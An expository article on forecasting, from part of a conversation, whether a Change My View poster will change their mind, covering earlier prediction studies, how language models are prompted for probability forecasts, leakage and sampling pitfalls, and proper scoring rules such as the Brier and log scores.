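# Forecasting from part of a conversation whether someone will change their mind

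## Predicting where a discussion is heading

Conversation forecasting means predicting how a conversation will end while it is still going on. The prediction is usually about a single event, such as two negotiators reaching a deal or an argument between colleagues turning into insults. Researchers have studied the problem since the mid-2000s, first in recordings and transcripts of negotiations and later in public discussions online. More recently, they have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate a probability, where earlier systems gave a yes or a no. Persuasion is a difficult case because it happens in someone's head, and an observer learns of it only if the person says so.

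*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) reprints a Reddit discussion that illustrates the task. The poster argued that drivers should be free to choose their own speed, outside school and work zones, as long as they do not drive recklessly. The poster reasoned that drivers are more comfortable, and so drive better, when they are not worrying about speed limits or police. Two people disagreed. The first asked, in a numbered list, who would decide what counts as reckless, how drivers would judge when to pass, and how courts and insurers would determine fault in an accident. The second asked the poster to imagine one driver doing 35 miles an hour and another wanting to do 65 on the same road, and described coming up behind a car at 40 on a highway with barely time to react. The task is to predict from this part of the discussion alone whether the poster will change their mind.

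The poster changed their mind and credited the second reply. Both replies had raised sensible objections, and a careful reader could have guessed wrong. Each message in such an exchange is called a turn. The outcome is the yes-or-no event the reader is trying to predict, coded 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A reader who leans towards yes without being sure can give a probability forecast, such as 60%.

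A forecaster can make an estimate before reading any of the conversation by using the base rate, which is the share of all conversations in a collection in which the outcome happened. If posters in comparable discussions change their minds 30% of the time, 30% is a reasonable starting point, and the text is useful only to the extent that it gives good reason to move up or down from there.

### Change My View and the delta

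The speeding discussion comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum that opened in January 2013. A poster states a view and the reasons for it, in at least 500 characters, and invites others to argue against it. The rules require posters to engage with their challengers, within three hours according to *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026). If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies to it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and keeps a public tally for each user.

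This arrangement is unusually convenient for research on persuasion. The person others were trying to persuade supplies the label and attaches it to a particular reply. Several people also try to persuade the same person on the same question, which holds constant much that would otherwise vary. Users other than the poster can award deltas too, but Tan and colleagues counted only the poster's. A delta records acknowledged change, so a private or partial shift can go unrecorded.

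Tan and colleagues gathered the forum's discussions from its opening to August 2015, more than 20,000 in total. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used a subset of 3,051 posts, with 293,297 comments and 34,911 speakers. The subset averages about 96 comments per post, compared with the roughly 50 that Nabhani and colleagues counted in the wider collection. Its discussions are therefore busier than usual, and rates measured on the whole forum may not hold for them.

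Tan and colleagues found that persuasion failed in about 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster, which puts the base rate of success near 30%. An individual challenger's chance is lower, because a discussion counts as a success if any challenger wins a delta. Early challengers also do better. In posts that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. This advantage held even among first-time participants in the forum, so it does not come merely from experienced debaters arriving first.

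The chance of a delta also varied with the length of the exchange. Tan and colleagues counted how many replies a challenger made in a back-and-forth involving only that challenger and the poster. Some engagement went with a higher chance of a delta, but the chance then fell sharply, to about one in 3,000 at five replies. None of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies succeeded. This does not show that a fifth reply does harm, and Tan and colleagues disclaim any causal reading of their results. A persuaded poster has little reason to go on arguing, so the exchanges that last are mostly ones in which persuasion has already failed. For a forecaster, five rounds without a delta are still evidence that none is coming.

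### Two early prediction tasks

Tan and colleagues built two prediction tasks from this material, and neither quite asks the question that the reader of the speeding discussion faced. In the first, a program receives two lines of argument against the same post, one of which won a delta, and has to pick the winner. To make the comparison about wording more than about content, the researchers matched each winning argument with the losing one whose opening reply shared the most vocabulary with it. They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity,

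J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of distinct words found in both replies divided by the number found in either, leaving out very common words such as "the". They dropped opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only ask for clarification, and kept only discussions with at least ten challengers. This left 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. The two replies about speeding form one such pair.

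Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. Choosing the longer opening reply gave about 60%, and choosing the challenger who wrote more over the whole exchange gave about 66%. Measures of how a reply's words relate to those of the original post reached 65.1% on opening replies alone, and they kept most of their predictive power when the researchers cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter. Winning replies tended to use content words that the poster had not used, which may mean they brought in something new.

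The second task is to predict, from the original post alone, whether any of at least ten people arguing against it will change the poster's mind. Tan and colleagues trained on 10,743 posts and tested on 1,529, keeping the natural imbalance between changed and unchanged views. Their best AUC was 0.54. AUC is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen post whose author changed their mind above one whose author didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. In a pilot study with paired posts, human readers also did no better than guessing and were right half the time.

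In the first task, exactly one of the two paired arguments succeeded, so the base rate is 50% and the program doesn't have to answer the harder question of whether the poster will change their mind at all. Someone reading a real discussion in progress can't assume that any argument will succeed. The second task does require predicting whether the poster will change their mind, but the program sees none of the discussion.

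### From a fixed portion to a running forecast

In both tasks, the researcher picks one portion of the conversation and predicts from that. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) call this a fixed snapshot in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*. The approach is older than Change My View. In *Thin slices of negotiation*, a 2005 manuscript, Curhan, Pentland and colleagues paired 112 business students for a simulated negotiation over a job package. A computer analysed the first five minutes of audio, measuring not the words but features of speech such as variation in vocal emphasis, time spent speaking and the frequency of very short back-and-forth utterances. Combinations of these features accounted for 30% of the variance in the points that candidates won and 27% in the points that recruiters won. The researchers selected the features using the same 46 negotiations from which they calculated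 these percentages, so the percentages do not show how well the method would predict the results of new negotiations.

*The Telling Tail* (Sokolova, Nastase and Szpakowicz, 2008) used the text of 2,557 negotiations over the sale of bicycle parts, conducted through a web-based system with a three-week limit. Of these, 55% ended in agreement, which is the accuracy a program would get by always predicting success. Programs that used only the presence or absence of certain negotiation words reached about 75%. They generally did better on the later part of a negotiation than on the earlier part, as one would expect with a deadline approaching. This is hard to use for forecasting, because nobody can pick out the last half or quarter of a negotiation until it is over.

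*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used only the first comment and the first reply of conversations between Wikipedia editors. It paired conversations from the same discussion page, one of which later turned into a personal attack while the other stayed civil. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common at the start of the conversations that went wrong, while greetings, thanks and hedges such as "I think" were more common in the others. A program using such cues picked the right conversation in 61.6% of pairs, and in 64.9% when an automatic toxicity score was added. Human volunteers were right on 72% of a sample of 100 pairs. The opening of a conversation therefore carries some information about how it ends, but not a great deal. As in Tan and colleagues' first task, the 50% base rate comes from the study's design, whereas only about one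 Wikipedia comment in a hundred is antisocial.

These arrangements are of limited use to a moderator who wants a warning. Two comments may be too few to reveal a dispute that builds up over six, and a longer window may close after the attack. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) calls this the problem of the "unknown horizon", because a live conversation can end or go wrong at any moment. The paper's system, CRAFT, first learned general patterns of conversation from many unlabelled discussions, then learned from labelled examples to recognise those heading for trouble. It produces a new score after every comment. On Wikipedia it classified 66.5% of conversations correctly, and its first warning came on average three comments before the attack. On Change My View it classified 63.4% correctly, but there it was predicting whether a moderator would remove a rude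 comment, not whether anyone would award a delta.

In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) made the training follow the conversation as well. This produced earlier warnings on high-quality data, with a small loss in F1, a measure that combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of attacks caught. The same change badly damaged performance on noisier data.

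The text systems all produced a class label: one argument or the other, success or failure, attack or no attack. CRAFT came closest to producing a probability. Its score runs from 0 to 1, and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil interpret it as a probability, but they then compare it with a threshold, and a single comment above the threshold marks the whole conversation as heading for an attack. A score just above the threshold therefore produces the same label as a score near 1. They evaluated the labels, but not whether about seven in ten conversations scored around 0.7 ended in an attack. There is reason to doubt that they did, because half the conversations in the data ended badly, far more than in ordinary use, and the researchers note that a stricter threshold would suit real conditions.

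In *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024) say they were the first in this line of research to propose and evaluate probabilistic forecasts. They cut each conversation at a random turn, asked language models how likely a given outcome was, and compared the stated probabilities with what happened.

### Who might use such forecasts

Most of the work on hostile conversations was meant to help moderators, who cannot read everything and could use a ranking of the discussions that most need attention. Tran and colleagues describe a tool for participants, ConvoWizard, which shows people in an online discussion how likely it is to turn hostile and whether the reply they are drafting would raise or lower the tension. They also mention that forecasting could help therapists anticipate how a session will go and customer-support chatbots track progress towards a goal. Because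 forecasting programs can reproduce biases in their training data, Tran and colleagues recommend using them under human supervision.

Forecasts of persuasion have had fewer concrete applications. Tan and colleagues thought people might like to know which views are resistant to change before challenging them. Freeborn and colleagues suggest online platforms designed for more productive discussion and tools for teaching argument, but they also warn that predictive models "could be weaponized for manipulation".

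Someone with a good forecaster could draft ten replies, get a probability of success for each, and post the one with the highest, whether or not its claims were true. How well this would work is uncertain, because a forecaster learns which features correlate with persuasion, not which ones cause it. For example, a conciliatory reply may precede a delta partly because the poster was already wavering and had invited a conciliatory tone. If so, the same reply would achieve little with a firmer poster.

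Finding the people most likely to be persuaded requires only accurate forecasts, not knowledge of causes, so the danger grows as forecasting improves. Tan and colleagues could barely predict from the opening post who would be persuaded, but they were working in 2016 with word counts and measures of style.

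## How the protocol cuts a conversation and asks for a forecast

To test whether a language model can forecast an outcome better than word counts can, researchers have to hide the conversation's ending from it. Sicilia and colleagues did this with conversations whose outcomes they already knew, in a task they called FortUne Dial (short for "Forecasting Uncertainty in Dialogue"). *BASIL* (2025), a later study of sycophancy (the tendency of language models to go along with what a user thinks), reuses these conversations and also shows its models a randomly chosen part of each.

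### Where the cut falls

For a conversation with L + 1 turns, the researchers draw a whole number K between 2 and L, with every value equally likely, and keep only the first K turns. The model always gets at least two turns, and at least one stays hidden. In a conversation of five turns, L is 4 and the cut falls after the second, third or fourth turn, each with a probability of one in three.

Sicilia and colleagues print part of a negotiation over an apartment advertised on Craigslist at $1,725 a month. The prospective tenant asks about the security deposit, then offers $800 for the first month. The landlord answers that this is much too low. The tenant asks, "What about $1,200?", and the text stops. The model has to estimate the chance that the tenant will get the best deal. The text shows that the tenant has raised the offer by $400 and the landlord has not lowered the price, but it doesn't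 show whether the landlord is about to accept less or how many turns are left.

The upper limit on K is inconsistent. In an appendix, Sicilia and colleagues use L for the full length of the conversation, which would allow a cut after the last turn. *Eliciting Uncertainty in Chain-of-Thought to Mitigate Bias against Forecasting Harmful User Behaviors* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) also draws K from 2 up to the full length. This hardly matters for the Supreme Court arguments in the original test, which average 218 turns, but it matters more for a collection of short negotiations over how to divide some items, which average five. If K can equal the full length, a model would be given one in four of the five-turn negotiations complete, including the turn in which the two sides agree or fail to.

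Sicilia and colleagues treated training and testing differently. They gave some models extra training on the task in five passes through the data, called epochs. In each epoch they sampled 750 conversations from every training collection and drew a new cut point for each. A conversation that stopped after its third turn in one epoch might stop after its eighth in the next. This gives several training examples for each known outcome and keeps the model from adapting to one stopping point. Over the five epochs a model was trained on roughly 19,000 to 23,000 partial conversations, though many were versions of the same conversation.

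The test used up to 550 conversations from each collection. Each was cut once, and every model and every version of the prompt got the same cuts, because some cuts make the question much easier than others. In one printed example, two Wikipedia editors disagree about whether a section on the Azeri people belongs in an article. OpenAI's GPT-4 put the chance of a personal attack at 25%, and the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 put it at 60%. An attack did follow. Both models were given the same two turns, so the gap cannot be due to one seeing more of the conversation.

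### The wording of the question

The prompt puts the partial conversation between start and end markers. It then gives a sentence of context, for example that a group of Wikipedia contributors are deciding whether to delete an article. In many versions, the next sentence gives a base rate, for example that conversations of this type end in deletion about 56% of the time. The prompt then asks for the percent probability that "this specific conversation" will end that way.

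Models without extra training also received general instructions to put themselves in the speakers' mindset and to answer in a set form, such as "OUTCOME = 70%". The instructions addressed the model as "NegotiationPredictionGPT". A model can play it safe by repeating the base rate. If it answers 56% in the deletion example, we can't tell from that answer alone whether it carefully read an evenly balanced debate or ignored the debate entirely.

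For Change My View, Freeborn and colleagues adapted a related prompt that describes the model as "an expert at predicting the beliefs and actions of others". They give the model the title and text of the original post and the reply so far, and ask whether the poster will change their opinion. They tell it to reason step by step and then answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

This question does not quite match the outcome. A poster who changes their mind privately awards no delta, so a model could judge the poster's state of mind correctly and still lose marks. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a prompt closer to the label. The model has to predict whether the poster awards a delta, which the prompt explains requires either a total shift or a substantial adjustment of the original position. However, the model can only answer true or false, not give a probability.

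### Direct and implicit forecasts

In a direct forecast, the model writes the probability in its answer and a small program extracts it. Sicilia and colleagues write this as

P̂ = p(T), where T ~ LM(Φ(D)).

D is the partial conversation, Φ(D) is the complete prompt built around it, and LM is the language model. T is the text the model produces, and p is the parser, a program that finds a number in that text. The parser first uses keywords such as "OUTCOME" to discard any explanation around the answer, because it could otherwise mistake a base rate quoted in the explanation for the forecast. It then looks for a percentage, then a ratio, then a decimal between 0 and 1.

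The symbol ~ means that T is a random draw. A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce 60% one time and 70% the next. Averaging several answers to the same prompt reduces this variation. *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind* (Sicilia and Alikhani, 2024) averages ten answers per prompt.

An implicit forecast does not depend on what the model writes. The prompt asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the speakers will reach a deal. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. The forecast is the probability of "yes":

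P̂ = exp(Z_yes / τ) / Σ_t exp(Z_t / τ).

Z_yes is the score for "yes", and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens t. The temperature τ controls how spread out the probabilities are, and Sicilia and colleagues set it to 1 when they compute the forecasts. If "yes" has a score of 2, "no" has a score of 1, and all other tokens together add 0.5 to the denominator, the forecast is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1) + 0.5) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 0.5), or about 70%.

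Some of the probability in this example goes to tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" would give 73%. Sicilia and colleagues estimated that this division changes their trained models' forecasts by about one percentage point on average. The difference could be much larger for a model that tends to begin its answers with other words, such as "Based on", because "yes" then gets a low probability even if the model would go on to predict a deal.

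An implicit forecast is the same every time for a given prompt and can take any value between 0 and 1, but researchers need the model's internal scores to calculate it. Sicilia and colleagues had access to those scores for Llama 2 and tested it with both implicit and direct forecasts. They tested GPT-4 with direct forecasts only. The two methods can give very different results on the same model, particularly before any extra training.

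### Turning a rating into a probability

A percentage is divided by 100 to give a probability. Studies that use ratings from 1 to 10 convert them in two ways. Sicilia and Alikhani divide the rating by 10 in both of their 2024 papers. Freeborn and colleagues use p = (k − 1)/9, where k is the rating, so the results range from 0 to 1.

| Rating | Divided by 10 | (k − 1)/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
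| 5 | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Both conversions turn a rating of 10 into 100%, but they differ more as the rating falls, reaching a gap of ten percentage points at a rating of 1. Neither is obviously right. The prompt in Sicilia and Alikhani's study of personal attacks defines 1 as "not likely at all" and 10 as "almost certainly", which is a little weaker than 100%. "Not likely at all" could reasonably mean 2% or 5%, but neither conversion can produce either value, because one turns the two lowest ratings into 0% and 11% and the other turns them into 10% and 20%.

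The choice of formula doesn't affect yes-or-no predictions with a 50% threshold, because ratings of 6 and above count as yes under both formulas and ratings of 5 and below count as no. It does affect how accurate the probabilities are. Suppose a model gives a rating of 1 to a hundred discussions and the poster awards a delta in ten of them. Dividing by 10 turns the rating into a probability of 10%, which matches the outcome, while the 2026 formula turns it into 0%, which is too low. A comparison of probabilities between a study that divides by 10 and one that uses the 2026 formula therefore partly reflects the difference in formulas.

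The extremes also cause problems for post-hoc scaling, in which researchers adjust a model's forecasts with one or two parameters fitted on a small labelled sample. Sicilia and colleagues' version starts by calculating log(p / (1 − p)), which is infinite when p is 0 or 1. A rating of 10 causes this problem under both conversions, and a rating of 1 causes it only under the 2026 formula. Researchers usually replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range, such as 0.01 and 0.99, but this is another arbitrary choice that affects the forecast.

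### What the cut reproduces

Sicilia and Alikhani attribute the uncertainty in these forecasts to future developments and unobservable mental states. Cutting a conversation preserves both sources of uncertainty, because the forecaster doesn't know what the next speaker will say and can judge what the speakers think only from their words. Cutting at a random point also hides the conversation's total length. If the cut always came halfway, the forecaster could double the number of turns to get the total, but with a random cut, six turns might come from a conversation of seven turns or of seventy.

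The test still differs from forecasting in a live conversation. The rule always hides at least one turn, so the forecaster can count on the conversation continuing, whereas in real life the latest message may be the last. The test also cuts each conversation only once, so it cannot show whether a model's forecast for a particular discussion rises as the poster softens or jumps about between turns. Live uses, such as the alerts for moderators that Tran and colleagues describe, require a new forecast as the conversation develops.

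The uncertainty created by the random cut is closer to a bystander's than to a participant's, although Freeborn and colleagues say that the cut emulates "the real-time uncertainty faced by discussants". The poster has some idea of how firmly they hold their view, and a challenger can change the chance of success by conceding a point in the next reply. The model lacks the poster's self-knowledge and cannot affect the conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* makes this role explicit by telling the model it is an "impartial external observer". Sicilia and colleagues instruct the model to adopt the speakers' mindset, which may change how it reads the text but adds no information about the speakers.

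An archive of finished conversations is also a selected sample. Tan and colleagues left out discussions whose poster had deleted their Reddit account by the time of collection, and for several analyses they required at least ten challengers or ten replies. Twenty minutes into a discussion, a forecaster can't know whether it will meet such conditions. The base rate among discussions that did may be wrong for those that have just begun.

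### Why random cuts and live conversations give different mixtures

Even with a complete archive, random cuts would not give the same mixture of conversations as live monitoring. An example with invented numbers has 330 short conversations with L = 4, of which 50% succeed, and 330 long ones with L = 12, of which 20% succeed. A researcher cuts each conversation once at random, then looks only at those cut at K = 3.

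A short conversation has a one-in-three chance of being cut there, and a long one has a one-in-eleven chance. On average, this group therefore contains 110 short conversations and 30 long ones. Short conversations make up 11 in every 14 of the group, although they are only half of the collection.

| | Short | Long | Total | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items cut at K = 3 | 110 | 30 | 140 | 61 (44%) |
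| Live conversations at turn 3 | 330 | 330 | 660 | 231 (35%) |

In live monitoring, all 660 conversations pass through their third turn, and 35% of them succeed. If a model learned from the test items to answer 44% at this point, its forecast would be almost nine percentage points too high, even though it matched the test results perfectly. The error would disappear if the model could tell from the first three turns whether a conversation would be short or long, because it could then answer 50% for short conversations and 20% for long ones in both settings. In practice, the length can usually be only partly inferred from those turns.

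The mixture changes again if a live system makes a forecast at every turn from 2 to L. Each short conversation then produces three forecasts and each long one eleven, so long conversations account for most of the forecasts. Only about 26% of all forecasts concern a conversation that goes on to succeed, compared with 35% in the random-cut test as a whole, which uses one item from each conversation. A system can therefore look well calibrated in the test but give probabilities that are too high in use, or too low if long conversations succeed more often than short ones.

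This is easy to correct when the full lengths are known, as they are in an archive. A researcher can weight each test item by L − 1, the number of places where the cut could have fallen. In the example, each of the 110 short items then counts three times and each of the 30 long items eleven times, which restores the equal mixture of 330 and 330. Alternatively, the researcher can choose one turn, such as the third, and test on every conversation that reached it.

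On Change My View, even the direction of the distortion depends on what counts as a conversation. Long exchanges between the poster and a single challenger almost always fail to change the poster's view, as in the example. But Tan and colleagues also found that posters are more likely to change their view when more challengers reply, although the effect levels off. Discussions with many participants tend to be long, so if a conversation means the whole discussion, longer ones may well succeed more often.

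### When the delta comes before the cut

Hiding the last turn conceals the outcome only if no earlier turn reveals it. In a negotiation, the two sides may agree on a price and then go on to arrange collection. The problem is more serious on Change My View, because the poster announces the outcome in the discussion, which can continue afterwards.

Tan and colleagues reproduce part of a discussion about legalising the tontine, an arrangement in which the surviving members of a group share the annual payouts from a common fund. One reply persuaded the poster, who awarded it a delta. DeltaBot confirmed the award, and the conversation under that reply continued. In a branch that had started earlier, the poster argued at length with a different user and neither gave way. Posters who awarded any deltas gave 1.5 on average, so some discussions contain more than one.

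If the cut comes after a delta, the model can read in the poster's own words that their view has changed. This is called leakage, because information about the outcome has reached the forecaster, and a high probability then no longer shows any ability to predict. In a long discussion, many of the possible cuts can leak the outcome. For example, if a post has 96 comments in order of time, about the average number in Freeborn and colleagues' data, and a delta comes at turn 30, about 70% of the possible cuts would leave the delta in view. This figure is again only an illustration, since the real one depends on when posters award their deltas.

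Tan and colleagues left the comment that awards the delta, and DeltaBot's reply to it, out of the lines of argument they analysed. They also removed edits that users had marked as edits, and for predictions from the original post alone they discarded every post containing the word "changed". The last two steps deal with a leak that cutting the conversation cannot prevent, wherever the cut falls. A poster who has been persuaded can add a note to the original post, and the note then appears in the first turn of the archived discussion.

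Freeborn and colleagues report no check for deltas awarded before the cut. They also do not explain how they turned a branching discussion into a single sequence of turns, and the seriousness of the problem depends largely on that method. If they ordered all comments by time, a delta from any branch could appear before the cut. If they followed one branch and left out the comments that award deltas, much less would leak, but they would have to decide whether a delta elsewhere in the discussion counts toward the outcome. A model that read only the branch of the tontine discussion where the poster kept their view would have good reason to predict failure, but it would be wrong if the outcome covered the whole discussion.

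The paper also describes the cut in two different ways. The abstract says that the models made their forecasts "halfway through each discussion", while the methods section describes a random intermediate turn. The abstract may be a loose summary, because random cuts fall near the middle on average. In a discussion of 97 turns, for example, the average K is 49. But the two procedures would produce different tests. If a delta came at turn 30 of those 97, a halfway cut would always reveal it, while a random cut would reveal it about 70% of the time. The methods section is probably the better guide, because it is more specific and names the protocol it follows.

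Each comment has a label showing whether it earned a delta, so the researchers could find the first delta in every discussion and drop the test items in which it comes before the cut. This would lower the base rate among late cuts, because the discussions removed are all successes. It would also bring the test closer to its purpose, because a forecast is useful only before the poster announces a change of mind.

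A language model's original training data may also have included the discussion. Tan and colleagues' collection, which covers 2013 to 2015, is publicly available, and the discussions were on the open web for years before the models existed. A model that has memorized how a discussion ended has an advantage no matter where the researchers cut it. Using discussions that began after the model's training data was collected would avoid this problem.

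## Why forecasts are scored by probability and not by accuracy

After the test, a researcher has a probability for each partial conversation and a record of whether the person changed their mind. The simplest way to compare them is to count every forecast above 50% as a yes and every other forecast as a no, then calculate the share that were right. This measure, accuracy, ignores how far each forecast was from 50%.

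A researcher cuts off 100 Change My View discussions partway through. In 30 of them, the poster later awards a delta. Three forecasters, A, B and C, estimate the chance of a delta in each discussion. B and C sort the discussions into the same two groups but assign different probabilities to them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Discussions | Posters who change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) |
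| B | 60% | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| B | 17% | 70 | 12 (17%) |
| C | 95% | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| C | 2% | 70 | 12 (17%) |

A never predicts a yes and is right about the 70 failures, so A's accuracy is 70%. B and C each get 18 successes and 58 failures right, so both have an accuracy of 76%. But when C gave a discussion a 95% chance, the poster changed their mind only 60% of the time, and when C gave 2%, about one in six did. B's probabilities can be used without correction, but C's would badly mislead anyone who relied on them.

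### What a threshold discards

Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls. This is a particular problem on Change My View, where persuasion usually fails and many sensible forecasts are below 50%. Suppose a fourth forecaster gives 45% to 60 discussions, of which 27 succeed, and 7.5% to the other 40, of which 3 succeed. Separating the two groups would help anyone deciding which discussions to follow, but all 100 forecasts count as a no, so the accuracy is 70%, the same as A's.

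F1 has the same weakness. Its formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of successes the forecaster predicted, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of successes the forecaster missed. B and C both have an F1 of 36 / (36 + 12 + 12) = 0.60, and A, who never predicts a success, has an F1 of 0. Leaving out the failures that a forecaster predicted correctly makes sense when the event is rare, because a program could otherwise do well by always predicting no. But it also favours forecasters who predict yes too often. Someone who gave all 100 discussions 60% would have an F1 of 0.46, far above A's, with a number twice the true rate. F1 can therefore look respectable when the probabilities are poor, as it does in Freeborn and colleagues' results.

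AUC doesn't need a threshold. It is 0.5 for A and about 0.71 for both B and C. It doesn't distinguish B from C because it uses only the order of the forecasts.

Accuracy is still the usual choice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half the papers reported accuracy, while scores for probabilities were rare.

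### Calibration and a stronger target

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the discussions given a certain probability, that proportion succeed. In symbols,

E[O | P̂ = p] = p for every probability p that the forecaster uses.

O is the outcome, P̂ is the forecast, and E[O | P̂ = p] is the average outcome among discussions with forecast p. B meets this condition apart from rounding, since 12 successes in 70 is 17.1%, but C does not.

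A is perfectly calibrated without reading any of the discussions. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast, though few people would call it informative. Calibration requires the forecast probabilities to match how often the event happens, but it doesn't require the forecaster to distinguish one discussion from another.

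Sicilia and colleagues therefore set a stronger target,

P̂ = E[O | D],

where D is the partial conversation itself. The forecast should equal the true chance of the outcome given the turns the forecaster can see. B may still fall short of this. The 30 discussions that B put at 60% could consist of 15 with a true chance of 90% and 15 with a true chance of 30%. Their average is 60%, so B is calibrated, but a better reader would have separated them.

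Researchers can check calibration by grouping discussions and counting successes, but they can't check the stronger target this way because each discussion ends only once and nobody observes its true chance. If B gives a poster a 60% chance of changing their mind and the poster doesn't, that doesn't show that 60% was wrong. Researchers can instead choose a score whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster gives the true chance.

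### Scores that are best at the true probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)².

N is the number of discussions, p_i the forecast for discussion i, and o_i its outcome. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Each of B's 18 successes at 60% adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the sum, and each of the 12 failures adds 0.36. The 70 discussions at 17% bring the total to 17.1, which divided by 100 gives B a Brier score of 0.171. A scores 0.210 and C scores 0.224. C tied with B on accuracy but has a worse Brier score than both B and A, who gave every discussion the same probability.

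A short calculation shows why this score suits the stronger target. Suppose the true chance of a delta is q and the forecaster gives p. The expected score is

E[(p − O)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecast does not affect the first term. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so giving the true chance is the only way to get the best expected score. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Sicilia and Alikhani use the same formula for conversations. They call the first term aleatoric uncertainty, meaning the randomness in the outcome, and the second epistemic uncertainty, meaning the forecaster's error. Because the error is squared, being 10 percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected score, while being 35 points off adds about 0.12.

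The score squares the distance between forecast and outcome because plain distance can reward forecasters for giving a probability they don't believe. If the true chance is 30%, a forecast of p has an expected distance of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest when p is 0. A forecaster who correctly believes 30% would therefore do best to answer 0%. In the example, the average distance is 0.42 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.25 for C, so plain distance ranks C, the most misleading forecaster, first.

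Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, class the error rate, which is one minus accuracy, as proper but not strictly proper. This means that giving the true chance achieves the lowest expected error rate, but so does giving any other number on the same side of 50%. When the true chance is 30%, answers of 2%, 30% and 49% all give the same expected error rate.

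The other common strictly proper score is the log score. It is −ln p if the outcome happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, averaged over all discussions, and again lower is better. A scores 0.611, B 0.523 and C 0.850. The order is the same as with the Brier score, but C's score is 39% worse than A's instead of 7%, because the log score penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Each of C's 12 failures at 95% scores 3.00, while the same failures score 0.92 each for B at 60%.

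Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives the example of an event with a true chance of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.10, and a forecast of 25% has one of 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours calling the event impossible, although many people would find 25% more sensible. The log score reverses the order, because a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

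That infinite penalty is also the log score's main practical drawback. With the conversion Freeborn and colleagues use, one wrong forecast at either end of the rating scale would make the average over all discussions infinite. Moving the extremes inwards would avoid this, but it is as arbitrary here as in post-hoc scaling. For this reason *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classification programs, reports the Brier score alongside the log score. Its Brier scores for yes-or-no questions are twice those here, because it adds the squared errors for both answers. Sicilia and colleagues use the log score to train models and the Brier score to evaluate them.

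### Separating calibration from resolution

C's Brier score is worse than A's even though C can tell discussions apart and A cannot. To see why, group the discussions by forecast. Let n_k be the number of discussions with forecast p_k, ō_k the proportion of them that succeed, and ō the proportion of all discussions that succeed. Then

BS = ō(1 − ō) + Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − ō_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(ō_k − ō)².

This is Murphy's decomposition. To derive it, we apply the earlier formula within each group, with ō_k in place of q, which gives an average score of ō_k(1 − ō_k) + (p_k − ō_k)². The first part is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The average variance within groups equals the variance of all outcomes minus the variance between groups, so substituting gives the three terms. Bröcker derived the same kind of decomposition for every strictly proper score, including the log score.

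The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, so it is 0.210 for all three forecasters. The second is the calibration error, often called "reliability", although a larger value means less reliable forecasts. The third, resolution, measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score.

B's two groups succeed 60% and about 17% of the time, which gives a resolution of 0.3 × 0.30² + 0.7 × 0.129² ≈ 0.039. C has the same groups and resolution, but its calibration error is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.151² ≈ 0.053, so its inaccurate probabilities hurt its score more than its ability to sort the discussions helps.

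| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.000 | 0.053 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.224 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Log score | 0.611 | 0.523 | 0.850 |

The two faults need different remedies. Post-hoc scaling with two parameters could turn C's 95% into 60% and its 2% into 17%, which would make C's forecasts identical to B's. Scaling can't help A, which forecasts 30% for every discussion, because any formula would still give every discussion the same number. To improve, A would have to base its forecasts on the content of each discussion.

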